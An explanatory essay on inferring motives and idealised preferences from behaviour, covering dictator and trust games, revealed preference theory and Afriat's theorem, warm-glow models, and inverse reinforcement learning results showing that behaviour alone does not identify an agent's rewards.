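# Inferring motives from behaviour, and the gap between revealed and idealised preferences

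## Motives, choices and idealised preferences

The same behaviour can come from different motives, and people regularly do things they would reject after thinking them over. Researchers in economics, psychology and ethics therefore use behaviour to infer both the motive behind an act and what the person would prefer with better information and more careful thought. Nobody can observe motives or preferences directly, so both inferences can be wrong even when the record of behaviour is complete.

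### One gift, five explanations

Economists often study generosity with the dictator game. An experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a sum of money, and the dictator decides how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. Suppose a dictator with $10 passes $5 to a stranger. In *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*, a review of such experiments, Bartoš and Levely (2023) explain that researchers usually interpret such a gift as altruism, a preference for helping others at a cost to oneself, because the dictator has no strategic reason to give. They add that dislike of inequality and compliance with norms might also motivate the gift.

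The dictator may care how the stranger fares, or she may be following a rule about fair division, whoever the other player is. *Experiments on norm focusing and losses in dictator games* treats the even split as the game's social norm of fairness. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) explore the broader idea that players bring norms into the laboratory and differ in how sensitive they are to them. If that is right, two people who care equally about strangers could give different amounts, one $5 and the other nothing.

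She may also expect something back. *Altruism and the pressure to share*, an experimental study from Tanzania, raises the possibility that an interaction the researcher takes to be one-off is part of a longer relationship between people who expect to meet again. Or she may want to look good. In *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm*, Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) argue that a concern for fairness alone does not explain how dictators behave, and hypothesise that people also like others to see them as fair.

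The remaining explanation is confusion. A dictator who wrongly thinks that the stranger can veto the division may offer $5 to protect her own $5. One who mistakes the money for play money thinks she loses nothing by being generous. In research on payment methods in the dictator game, Brañas-Garza found that many participants misunderstood instructions about hypothetical payment. Even when a dictator is confused, the gift still comes from an ordinary motive, such as self-interest. Confusion is not a separate motive, and only changes which act seems to serve the existing one.

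Experimenters try to rule out some of these explanations by keeping the players anonymous, to remove concerns about reputation, and by running the game only once, to remove the prospect of repayment. *AVPR1A Variant Associated with Preschoolers' Lower Altruistic Behavior*, a genetic study of young children, concludes from these two features that the dictator game measures "pure altruism". That conclusion is too strong, because a norm of equal division can still guide an anonymous player in a one-off game, and a player who is anonymous to the stranger may still care what the experimenter thinks of her.

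### What happens when the situation changes

The explanations lead to different predictions once the game changes. Suppose that dictators leave their gifts in identical sealed envelopes, so that neither the stranger nor the experimenter can learn who gave what. A dictator who cares about the stranger has the same reason to give as before. One who hoped to be repaid or to look good no longer has that reason, because nobody else will know what she gave. Norm-followers are harder to predict. Someone who has made the rule her own will still give half, but someone who obeyed it for fear of disapproval, a motive close to wanting to look good, will stop.

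Changing the cost of giving works differently. If the experimenter triples whatever the dictator gives, each dollar the stranger receives costs the dictator only 33 cents. A dictator who follows a norm of equal final amounts then gives $2.50, which leaves both players with $7.50. A dictator whose norm is to hand over half still gives $5, and the stranger ends up with $15. Concern for the stranger could lead a dictator to give more, because each dollar does three times as much for him. It could also lead her to give less, because if she only wanted him to have about $5, she can stop at $1.67. Calling a dictator altruistic therefore yields no prediction here without some account of how she weighs the stranger's money against her own.

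In another version of the game, the stranger can refuse the division, in which case both players get nothing. A selfish dictator, who would have kept the whole $10, now has to offer an amount she thinks he will accept. A dictator who already gave half out of kindness or principle has no reason to change. An offer of $5 is therefore weaker evidence of concern for others than it is in the plain dictator game, because self-interest can also produce it.

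In these comparisons, a *motive* is the aim or concern that produces an act and would produce different acts if the situation changed. Two people with different motives can behave identically until the situation changes in a way that matters to only one of them.

### The standard games

Researchers have settled on a few games that include such changes. In *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology*, Claessens, Sibley and colleagues (2023) used the following versions, in which players earn points that the experimenters convert into money.

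- In the dictator game, player A receives 100 points and decides how many to transfer to player B. Player B can only accept the result.
- In the trust game, both players start with 50 points, and A decides whether to send all 50 to B, knowing that they will triple to 150 on the way. B then decides how many of those 150 points to send back.
- In the ultimatum game, A decides how many of 100 points to offer B, while B names the lowest offer that he will accept. If the offer falls below that minimum, both players end with nothing.
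- In the public goods game, four players with 100 points each decide at the same moment how much to put into a shared project, which doubles the contributions and pays them out evenly to all four. A contributor gets back only half a point for each point she puts in, yet the players end with 200 points each if everyone contributes everything and with 100 each if nobody contributes.
- In the third-party punishment game, A may take points from B (B loses 50, A gains 30), and an onlooker, C, may then spend up to 20 points to punish A. In second-party punishment, two players first decide whether to transfer points to each other, and each can then pay to punish the other; in both games every point spent removes five from its target.

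Claessens and colleagues ran each game once, between anonymous players, and asked every participant to make the decisions for every role. Other researchers vary these details, and in the usual trust game, for instance, the sender may send any part of her endowment.

None of the games isolates one motive. A generous proposer in the ultimatum game may fear rejection, care about the responder or dislike having the larger share. Altruism, dislike of inequality and norms of fairness can each explain contributions to the public good. Bartoš and Levely list altruism, attitudes to risk, a preference for efficient outcomes and fear of betrayal among the possible influences on how much people send in the trust game. A dictator who shares when a third party can punish may be generous or expect the punisher to enforce a sharing norm.

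Researchers can learn more about motives by comparing a person's choices across games. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* subtracts what a person gives in a dictator game from what they send in a trust game, and treats the difference as the amount sent in the hope of a return. This is sensible, but it isolates that amount only if the games differ in no other way that matters to the player. Sending money to someone who may keep it is also a gamble, so the difference will reflect the player's attitude to risk as well as their hope of repayment.

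### The worker who does not save

Everyday choices add a further difficulty, because people sometimes act against their own view of what they should do. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes a company where two-thirds of the workers surveyed thought they were saving too little for retirement. A third of those who thought so planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

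The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. A belief is what the agent takes to be true or likely. Different combinations of preferences and beliefs can explain the same behaviour. The worker may care little about her old age and have a realistic idea of what health care will cost her by then, or she may care a great deal and badly underestimate the cost. Beshears and colleagues use this example to show how hard it is to distinguish impatience from a bad forecast when the only evidence is a low saving rate.

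To act, an agent needs preferences, beliefs and a decision procedure, which is the process, rational or not, that turns preferences and beliefs into actions. In textbook decision theory, she weights the value of each outcome by its probability and takes the option with the highest total. The worker's procedure may be cruder, such as leaving the form until next week and accepting her employer's default in the meantime. In *Dictator game giving*, Bolton, Katok and Zwick propose that dictators use a procedure in which personal and social rules limit self-interest. This differs from weighing the stranger's gain against one's own loss, even when both procedures lead to a gift of $5.

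The worker's *revealed preference* is a ranking of options that would rationalise her observed choices. On the simplest construction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an option counts as at least as good as another if the agent chose it from some set that contained both. The worker could have saved the money but spent it, so she reveals a preference for spending, provided that her other choices are consistent with this one. There is disagreement about whether the ranking corresponds to anything in her mind. Some economists treat preferences as mere summaries of choice patterns, and others treat them as mental states that cause choices. Guala rejects both readings and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on the agent's beliefs.

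The revealed ranking may also depend on when she chooses. Beshears and colleagues give a numerical example. Suppose saving lowers the worker's satisfaction by 4 units on the day and raises it by 6 units one period later, and she counts anything in the future at half its value. Well in advance, both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so she values saving at −2 + 3 = 1 and plans to do it. When the day comes, the loss counts in full, so she values saving at −4 + 3 = −1 and spends the money. Her choices in advance and on the day therefore reveal opposite preferences, and the calculation does not determine which deserves more weight.

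Her *stated preference* is what she says she prefers or would choose. Researchers often have little other evidence about things that people don't buy. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, mentions surveys that put values on environmental goods, states of health and accident risks. Researchers can treat an answer as one more piece of behaviour, or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. Economists have traditionally dismissed self-reports because people lose nothing by answering inaccurately. Beshears and colleagues argue that self-reports deserve some weight, because they help to predict what people do later and because a wish to impress can distort actions as well as words.

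Finally, her *idealised preference* is what she would prefer if she were informed, reflective and free of errors of reasoning. Theories differ on the exact conditions. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, requires thorough deliberation, full relevant information and a calm mood. Beshears and colleagues instead use the term *normative preferences*, meaning those that represent a person's actual interests. Showing that these always match idealised preferences takes a further argument. Sugden doubts that there is any empirical basis for talk of "true" preferences behind inconsistent choices.

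The worker's idealised preference may differ from the one she voices. She might say that she should save more because thrift is respectable. If she is young, poorly paid and likely to earn far more in ten years, a careful look at her finances might persuade her that spending now is sensible.

### Two separate inferences

We can infer an agent's motives from her behaviour by asking what she would do in other situations if she herself stayed the same. Would the worker start saving if the form were shorter, or if her colleagues could see her balance? The answers help to distinguish a love of spending, a dislike of paperwork and indifference to what others think. To infer her idealised preferences, we instead keep her options the same and ask what she would choose if she understood compound interest, had thought about old age and were not tired.

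Answering one of these questions may not answer the other. A researcher might establish that the worker fails to save because she hates paperwork, and still not know how much she would want to save after reflection. Another might find that workers like her save more after financial training, without learning why they saved less before. Similarly, a researcher could know that the dictator gave $5 to look good without knowing whether, on reflection, she would be content with that or wish she had kept the money.

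People confuse motives with idealised preferences when they say that the worker "deep down" wants to save. The claim may be true if it means that she would want to save under ideal conditions. But it does not follow that a desire to save motivates her now, because a motive has to produce acts and an idealised preference may never have produced any.

Inferring a motive and inferring an idealised preference draw on some of the same evidence. Beshears and colleagues treat behaviour as the joint product of normative preferences and other factors, such as analytic errors, myopic impulses, inattention and misinformation. To recover the preferences, a researcher has to work out how much of the behaviour is due to the other factors, which requires some account of the worker's beliefs and decision procedure. Inferring the worker's motive also requires such an account. Economists call this a problem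 of *identification*. A motive or preference is identified when the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one answer. The worker's low saving rate fits impatience with accurate beliefs, patience with mistaken beliefs, and patience with accurate beliefs and a habit of putting things off, so the rate alone identifies neither her motive nor her idealised preference.

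## What consistent choices reveal

The worker's saving rate is a single observation, and almost any ranking of her options would fit it. Fewer rankings would fit a longer record of choices made at different prices and incomes. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building consumer theory on such records, because economists had lost faith in utility as a psychological quantity. His approach, now called revealed preference theory, starts by testing whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. Many people come close to passing this test, but passing it reveals almost nothing about their motives.

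### From the weak axiom to Afriat's theorem

Samuelson's condition, the *weak axiom*, applies to pairs of choices. If an agent buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she must never buy the second when she could have afforded the first.

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four pears. Later, apples cost $2 and pears $1, and she spends $10 on four apples and two pears. Each time, she passes over the other bundle, which would have cost only $8 at the prices she faced. No fixed ranking of bundles in which more fruit is better can explain both purchases.

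With three or more goods, a shopper's choices can be consistent for every pair and still form a cycle. Suppose she has $2 a day and buys one piece of fruit. On Monday she buys an apple for $2, when a pear costs $1 and a plum $3. On Tuesday she buys a pear for $2, when a plum costs $1 and an apple $3. On Wednesday she buys a plum for $2, when an apple costs $1 and a pear $3. She never reverses a choice between the same two fruits, so the weak axiom holds, yet her purchases imply that she prefers apple to pear, pear to plum and plum to apple. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker introduced the strong axiom, which rules out cycles of any length.

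Economists now often use the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, which also forbids cycles but allows ties. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, call one bundle revealed preferred to another if the agent bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. A record violates GARP if it contains a cycle of these relations with at least one strict step. Someone who is indifferent between two bundles with the same price can buy one today and the other tomorrow without violating GARP.

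An agent who maximises a utility function that rises with the quantity of every good will always satisfy GARP. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, then some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises it, meaning that each bundle the agent bought has at least as much utility as anything else she could have afforded. (Concavity means, roughly, that extra units bring diminishing benefits.)

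The proof gives each purchase *t* a utility level u(t) and a positive number λ(t), which acts as the value of an extra dollar on that occasion. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers that satisfy this inequality for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*:

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle *s* at prices *t* − cost of bundle *t* at prices *t*)

In the apples and pears example, the second bundle was $2 cheaper than the first at the first prices, so u(2) ≤ u(1) − 2λ(1). The first bundle was $2 cheaper than the second at the second prices, so u(1) ≤ u(2) − 2λ(2). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2 × (λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible because both λs are positive. When suitable numbers do exist, they give a utility for every bundle, including those the agent never bought. To find a new bundle's utility, we substitute it for *s* on the right-hand side of the inequality for each purchase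 and take the lowest result.

Afriat's theorem guarantees that at least one utility function fits purchases that satisfy GARP, but other functions may fit the same purchases and rank the bundles that the agent never bought differently. The agent also may not consult any ranking when she chooses. Suppose she learned from her mother to spend half her fruit money on apples and half on pears. Whatever the prices, this rule maximises the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears, so her purchases satisfy GARP even though she never compares two bundles. The inference from purchases to preferences also depends partly on the assumption that more is better. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, an agent who was indifferent between all bundles could have made any purchases.

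### How far choices fall short

People make mistakes, and a researcher may not want to reject the whole theory because of a small one. *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (Varian, 1990) describes an index that Afriat proposed for this purpose. The researcher multiplies the agent's spending on every occasion by the same fraction when working out what the agent could have afforded. The index is the largest fraction at which the violations disappear.

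The buyer of apples and pears spent $10 each time and passed over a bundle that cost $8. If the researcher counts only 90% of her spending, or $9, the $8 bundle is still strictly cheaper and her choices still violate GARP. At 80% the two amounts are equal, so the bundle she passed over is no longer strictly cheaper and her choices satisfy GARP. Her index is therefore 0.8. If she has a stable ranking, she wasted up to a fifth of her money.

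Varian sets his cut-off at 95%, "perhaps for sentimental reasons". He applied refined versions of the index to the purchases of 38 long-term hospital patients. The patients earned tokens and spent them on cigarettes, sweets, clothes and other items while the experimenters doubled and halved prices over seven weeks. Nine patients violated GARP. Eight of them scored above 0.9 and the other scored 0.81, slightly better than the buyer of apples and pears.

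A good score means little unless the agent had a real chance of failing. If prices stay the same while her income doubles every year, and she spends it all, each new bundle costs more than she could have paid before, so she cannot violate GARP even if she chooses at random. A useful test needs budgets that cross, so that each includes bundles the other excludes.

### Giving as a purchase

Money for oneself and money for someone else can also be treated as two goods, as James Andreoni and John Miller did in an experiment published in 2002. Participants made a series of decisions in a dictator game, each time dividing tokens between themselves and another player. The value of a token to each player changed from one decision to the next, which changed the price of giving.

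Over 98% of the participants made choices consistent, or very nearly consistent, with maximising a utility function over the two payoffs. About a quarter were simply selfish. Andreoni and Miller sorted the participants into three types by the utility function that fitted them best, although the fit was only rough for some. The first type maximises her own payoff, the second maximises the smaller of the two payoffs and so equalises them, and the third maximises the total. The table shows what each type would do with 60 tokens at two prices.

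| Type | Token worth 1 point if kept, 2 if passed | Token worth 2 points if kept, 1 if passed |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Passes 0; payoffs 60 and 0 | Passes 0; payoffs 120 and 0 |
| Equal payoffs | Passes 20; payoffs 40 and 40 | Passes 40; payoffs 40 and 40 |
| Largest total | Passes 60; payoffs 0 and 120 | Passes 0; payoffs 120 and 0 |

When giving is expensive, a dictator who wants the largest total payoff makes the same choice as a selfish one. Varying the price of giving separates the two, which a single decision could not have done. The experiment is also good evidence that generous people are not simply acting erratically, since their choices at different prices are about as consistent as ordinary purchases.

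Consistent choices in a dictator game reveal much less about why people give than about how they divide money. Three dictators might always equalise the payoffs for different reasons. One cares about the stranger and wants him to do as well as she does. Another would feel guilty if she came out ahead, and would rather never have met him. The third was brought up to split windfalls evenly and does so without thinking about him. The same utility function, the smaller of "my money" and "your money", fits all three at any price the experimenter might set. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to change something other than the payoffs and prices, such as by letting them leave quietly before the game begins.

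Dolgopolov and Freer (2018), in *Revealed social preferences*, note that passing GARP is compatible with envy as well as altruism, and set out stricter tests for particular theories. To count as averse to inequality, a dictator must satisfy GARP and never leave the other player with more than she keeps. The test for "increasing benevolence" checks that her willingness to pay for the other player's gains does not fall as her own payoff rises. A selfish dictator passes both tests, because she never gives anything away and her willingness to pay never falls. The tests can refute a theory about a dictator's preferences, but passing them does not show that she dislikes inequality or feels any benevolence.

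They also prove that, in dictator games with prices of this kind, choices that fit one measure of inequality fit all of them. A researcher therefore cannot tell from such games whether a dictator minds the difference between the payoffs or the way the total is shared. The responder's decisions in an ultimatum game can distinguish the two.

### The dispute over psychology

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that economists do not need to settle questions like these. In their view, economic models exist to explain choices, so brain scans and other psychological measurements can neither confirm nor refute them. Further choices will separate two models that predict different choices, and economists have no reason to care which model is right if both predict the same ones. Gul and Pesendorfer do accept that psychology can inspire economic models, as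 the blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) makes clear. A reply, *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because no general choice procedure can reveal all of its content.

Gul and Pesendorfer are right that the right choices could separate care from guilt. But a researcher has to think of a situation that would separate them, and a utility function over two payoffs doesn't indicate which situation would do this. A researcher who suspects guilt knows to offer the dictator a way out. Idealised preferences are harder to accommodate, because an agent may never face a choice while fully informed and reflective.

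Amartya Sen complained in 1977 that economists were using a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare and her actual choices. He distinguished *sympathy*, in which another person's suffering makes the agent herself worse off, from *commitment*, in which she acts for a reason other than her own welfare, even at a cost to it. Someone who tries to stop torture because she cannot bear to hear about it acts from sympathy, while someone who is not distressed by it but tries to stop it because she thinks it wrong acts from commitment. An economist can construct a ranking that fits either person's choices, but if commitment is common, he cannot treat that ranking as a measure of how well off the agent is.

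Commitment to a rule can also lead people to violate the axioms. In another of Sen's examples, a guest politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. He chooses nothing over an apple on one occasion and an apple over nothing on the other. An economist can restore consistency by treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options. But to justify that description, she has to know that the guest cares about not taking the last apple, which is the motive she hoped to infer from his choices. If she may redescribe options without that justification, she can make any record of choices consistent, and the axioms no longer test anything.

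Daniel Hausman makes a similar point about beliefs. Romeo kills himself when he could have lived with Juliet because he thinks she is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her. In Hausman's view, we can infer a preference from a choice only if we also know what the agent believes about the options. The confused dictator in the laboratory who fears a veto also acts on a false belief.

Critics have taken such cases to show that revealed preference theory is incoherent, since it has to rely on the mental states it was meant to avoid. Johanna Thoma defends the theory by arguing that the cases show only that economists must take agents' beliefs into account when describing their options. Described this way, Romeo's options were death and life without Juliet, and economists can still treat preferences as patterns in behaviour.

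This is a reasonable answer to the charge of incoherence. It also means a researcher has to know something about an agent's mind before he can say what her choices reveal. Thoma and Hausman agree on this, and their remaining disagreement is about what preferences are.

### How preferences respond to kindness

Some economists have tried to infer more from choices by adding assumptions. Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj (2009), in *Revealed Altruism*, start from an agent's willingness to pay, the amount of her own income she would give up to raise another person's by one dollar. They call one set of preferences *more altruistic than* another if it implies at least as high a willingness to pay at every combination of incomes. Willingness to pay is negative when the agent would spend money to make the other person poorer, so "more altruistic" sometimes only means less spiteful.

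They then propose two axioms about how preferences change during a game. Under Axiom R, a more generous choice by the first player makes the second player's preferences more altruistic. Under Axiom S, the second player reacts most strongly when the first player has overturned the status quo, less strongly when he has upheld it, and least when he had no choice.

Evidence for Axiom R is easy to misread. In the usual trust game, each player starts with $10 and transfers are tripled. If the sender transfers $2, he has $8 left and the responder has $16. If he transfers $5, he has $5 and she has $25. She may return more in the second case because he was kinder to her. But even if her preferences haven't changed, she may return more because she is now much richer than he is and can give at less sacrifice.

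To separate the two, Cox and colleagues used data on 32 pairs who played the trust game and another 32 in which the experimenter, rather than a sender, gave the responder the same options. In the trust game, responders returned about 58 cents more for each extra dollar sent. The corresponding figure in the control condition was 69 cents lower, so the amount returned did not rise.

In their neatest test, one player, the leader, chooses how much to produce, and then a second player, the follower, chooses her own output. The more the leader produces, the worse the follower's options are. Leaders chose twice between outputs of 6 and 9, and twice between 9 and 12. An output of 9 is the greedy choice in the first pair and the generous one in the second, but the follower's possible payoffs are the same in both. On average, the 24 followers were willing to pay about 6 cents to reduce the leader's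 income by a dollar when 9 had been the generous choice, and about 14 cents when it had been the greedy one. Followers were a little spiteful in both cases, and more so towards leaders who could have been kinder.

No fixed utility function over the two payoffs can explain that difference. The experiment therefore rules out a class of explanations that Andreoni and Miller's results did not, although the sample is small. It does not show why the followers acted as they did. They may have resented the leader, followed a rule of treating others as others treat them, or concluded from his choice that he was selfish and deserved less, and Axiom R is compatible with all three motives.

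### Preferring one option and aspiring to another

In *Revealed preferences and aspirations in warm glow theory*, Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013) try to separate what an agent prefers from what she thinks she ought to choose. In their model, each option has a utility, and on each occasion the agent aspires to one of the options, often on ethical grounds. She receives a fixed bonus D, a "warm glow", for choosing that option. She therefore acts on her aspiration if it means giving up less than D in utility, and otherwise takes the option she prefers.

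They illustrate this with a woman who aspires to give a charity whatever it asks for. Asked for a small donation, she makes one. Asked for either a small or a large donation, she gives nothing. This violates the weak axiom, since adding a third option reverses her choice between giving a little and giving nothing. The model can accommodate this, as some invented numbers show. Suppose giving nothing has a utility of 0, a small donation −5 and a large one −20, and D, the bonus for choosing what she aspires to, is 10. When the charity asks only for a small donation, giving it is worth −5 + 10 = 5, which beats 0. When the charity asks for either, she aspires to give the large one, which is worth −20 + 10 = −10. The small donation no longer brings the bonus and is worth −5, so she gives nothing.

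Whether a researcher can recover her preferences and aspirations depends on what he knows or assumes.

If an observer knows nothing about a chooser's aspirations and places no restriction on them, he can recover nothing from her choices. Any record of choices fits the model, because he can always suppose that she aspired to whatever she chose.

If he can observe her aspirations, perhaps by asking her, he can learn about her preferences from the cases in which she fails to live up to them. When she aspires to make a large donation and gives nothing, he can infer that she prefers giving nothing to every other option, and that she prefers it to the large donation by more than D. She makes a small donation when she aspires to make one, but doesn't make a large donation when she aspires to that, so she must prefer the small donation to the large one, even though she has never chosen between them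 on the basis of preference alone. If she always does what she aspires to do, he can infer nothing about her preferences from her choices.

The remaining possibility is that he cannot observe her aspirations but can assume that they are *ordered*, meaning that if she aspires to an option on a long menu, she also aspires to it on any shorter menu that includes it. He can then sometimes infer her aspiration from her choices. Suppose she makes the small donation when it is the only one on offer, but gives nothing when the large one is also available. If giving nothing had been her aspiration on the longer menu, it would also have been her aspiration on the shorter one, and she would have given nothing there too. So she gave nothing because she preferred to, and her small donation must have come from her aspiration. The researcher can also predict that she will give nothing if the charity offers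 only the large donation.

The inference works because her choices were inconsistent. If she had obeyed the weak axiom throughout, the researcher could have attributed all her choices to preference or all of them to aspiration, and would have had no evidence from the record to decide between the two accounts.

Cherepanov and colleagues apply the idea to voting. In one survey, 13% of respondents said they had voted when they had not, and 1% said they had abstained when they had voted. If these people aspired to do what they claimed to have done, then 13 out of 14 of them preferred to stay at home. The researchers take this to support the view that people vote largely from a sense of civic duty. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the calculation leaves out everyone who told the truth, including those who voted and said so, and because a person may claim to have voted because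 she wants to impress the interviewer, without having aspired to vote.

It is also unclear what the model's "aspiration" stands for. The paper acknowledges that the formula can equally describe a person who prefers unhealthy food and suffers a psychological penalty D unless she eats what she thinks she should. If D is instead a reward for keeping the status quo, the formula can describe someone who changes her current arrangement only when the gain is large enough. A worker who keeps her employer's default saving rate out of inertia could then look just like one who keeps it on principle. Experimenters can tell them apart by changing the default and seeing whether each worker's choice changes with it.

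## Why behaviour alone does not fix motives

Most of the models described so far assume a particular link between what an agent wants and what she does. Cherepanov and colleagues' donor, for example, adds any warm glow to the utility of each option and takes the option with the highest total. Computer scientists have found that unless an observer assumes something about how an agent makes decisions, even a complete record of what she would do in every situation is compatible with any preferences at all.

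### Working back from actions to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A computer then searches for the *policy*, or rule for choosing an action in every situation, that collects the most reward over time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of recovering the reward function from an observed policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to use it to teach machines skills by example and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

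Ng and Russell assumed that the observed policy was optimal, and still found that many reward functions fit it. A reward function that is zero everywhere always fits, because every policy is optimal when nothing is rewarded, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives a machine a reward function to use, but there is no reason to think that the agent's own reward function is the one that maximises that margin.

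Some of the ambiguity matters for motives. Suppose a woman walks to the market every Saturday when she could stay at home, which is worth 2 to her. The walk may be worth 0 to her and the market 4, or the reverse. Either way, going out is worth 4 in total, so she goes. As long as the walk always ends at the market, her behaviour will not show which of the two she enjoys.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result for agents who choose better actions more often without always choosing the best. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each situation, and let β be the weight the agent gives to the next period. Her behaviour stays the same if we replace her reward function with this one:

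new reward = old reward + β × (expected Φ of the next situation) − (Φ of the current situation)

In the example, β is 1, and Φ is 4 at the market and 0 elsewhere, so the walk's reward rises from 0 to 4 and the market's falls from 4 to 0. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to a wider class of problems and adds that rewards can differ in situations the agent never reaches.

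Researchers sometimes choose by convention among the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how a normalisation rule picks out a single one. Such a rule might attribute all of the woman's enjoyment to the walk, but the researcher would not have discovered this about her. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more substantive condition, in which the reward is exactly identified if the researcher knows of some policy that would bring the agent zero reward on average in every situation. The researcher would have to learn this from something other than the woman's choices.

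Changing the situation usually works better. When the market closes for a week, the woman will still go out if she enjoys the walk, but will stay at home if she went for the market. A researcher who watches a rational agent in enough different environments can in principle determine everything about the agent's reward except its scale and zero point, which do not affect how the agent ranks its options.

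Inferring a player's motives from games also requires seeing her play against different strategies, because her behaviour towards one opponent may reveal little. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) models a player's reward as a weighted sum of several features. Her responses to a fixed strategy provide one fewer equation for those weights than she has available actions. A player who can only accept or refuse an offer therefore provides one equation, which is too few to separate the weights she puts on her own money, the other player's money and fairness.

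### When the agent may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent is rational. They describe her by a reward function and a planner, the decision procedure that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. They also assume the observer knows her entire policy, so he can already predict everything she will do. The remaining question is which combinations of reward function and planner would produce that policy.

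The table gives four explanations for why a worker spends her spare income on payday when she could save it. The first three are Armstrong and Mindermann's, and the last is closer to what her friends might believe.

| Account | Reward from spending | Reward from saving | Decision procedure | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward | Spends |
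| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward | Spends |
| Rule-follower | 0 | 0 | Spends, whatever the rewards | Spends |
| Procrastinator | 0 | 1 | Seeks the higher reward but puts off paperwork | Spends |

Watching the worker in more situations does not help us choose between the three accounts, because we can adjust each one to fit whatever she does. Suppose she saves whenever her employer enrols her automatically. We can then give the maximiser a reward of 1 for spending when there is a form to fill in and 1 for saving when there is not, give the minimiser the same rewards with a minus sign, and make the rule-follower's rule slightly longer.

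The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is one line, since one possible planner produces the policy whatever the reward. The worker's behaviour therefore cannot rule out that she most values being destitute.

This problem is deeper than the one about the market. Closing the market separated two motives because they led to different acts, but the maximiser, the minimiser and the rule-follower act alike in every possible situation. Gul and Pesendorfer would see no reason for an economist to choose between them. An adviser would, because he should help the maximiser spend and the minimiser save, while nothing he does will matter to the rule-follower. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that for any policy the adviser adopts, there is a reward function under which it falls short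 of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. He cannot use her behaviour to rule out that reward function.

Nothing we have observed a real worker do rules out the minimiser as an account of her. Hardly anyone would take that account seriously, so our confidence in rejecting it must come from something other than her behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often deal with contrived hypotheses by preferring simpler ones, and the minimiser seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their three strange accounts are very simple by this measure.

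Running the planner on the reward has to produce the worker's whole policy, so no account of her can be much simpler than the policy itself. To describe the rule-follower, we write the program for the policy and add an instruction to ignore the reward. To describe the maximiser, we write the same program and add a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. Each description is only a line or two longer than the program for the policy, so both are close to the simplest possible. A plausible account has to reproduce the same policy and also specify which parts of it are preference and which are error.

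Choosing the simplest explanation also does not settle whether the procrastinator likes or dislikes saving. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and adds only a few characters to the program. A procrastinator who wants to save but keeps failing is therefore about as simple to describe as one who dislikes saving, pursues what she dislikes, and avoids saving only by mistake.

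Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for "reasonable" programming languages, those in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. They concede that someone could invent a language in which the plausible account is the shortest. Accounts that are "about as simple" as each other can also still differ by several bits. If every extra bit halves an account's prior probability, a ten-bit difference gives odds of about a thousand to one. A preference for simplicity might then favour the procrastinator over her mirror image in one language and do the opposite in another, and a result that depends on the choice of language is not evidence about what a worker wants.

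Their further claim, that plausible accounts are much more complex than the strange ones, is a conjecture. They support it by pointing out how much detail a plausible account would need. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify the size of every such bias in every situation. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. This suggests, but does not prove, that no short rule would extract a plausible account from a policy.

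Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the rule-follower among the simplest accounts. Requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex excludes all three strange accounts, but it allows mixtures of them, such as an agent who follows a fixed rule on weekdays and maximises a made-up reward at weekends.

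### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that he cannot derive these from observation alone. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples. These include the assumptions that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, that this is not a good thing, and that a person's moral values matter more than her tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share many of these assumptions, even if they seldom state them, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong.

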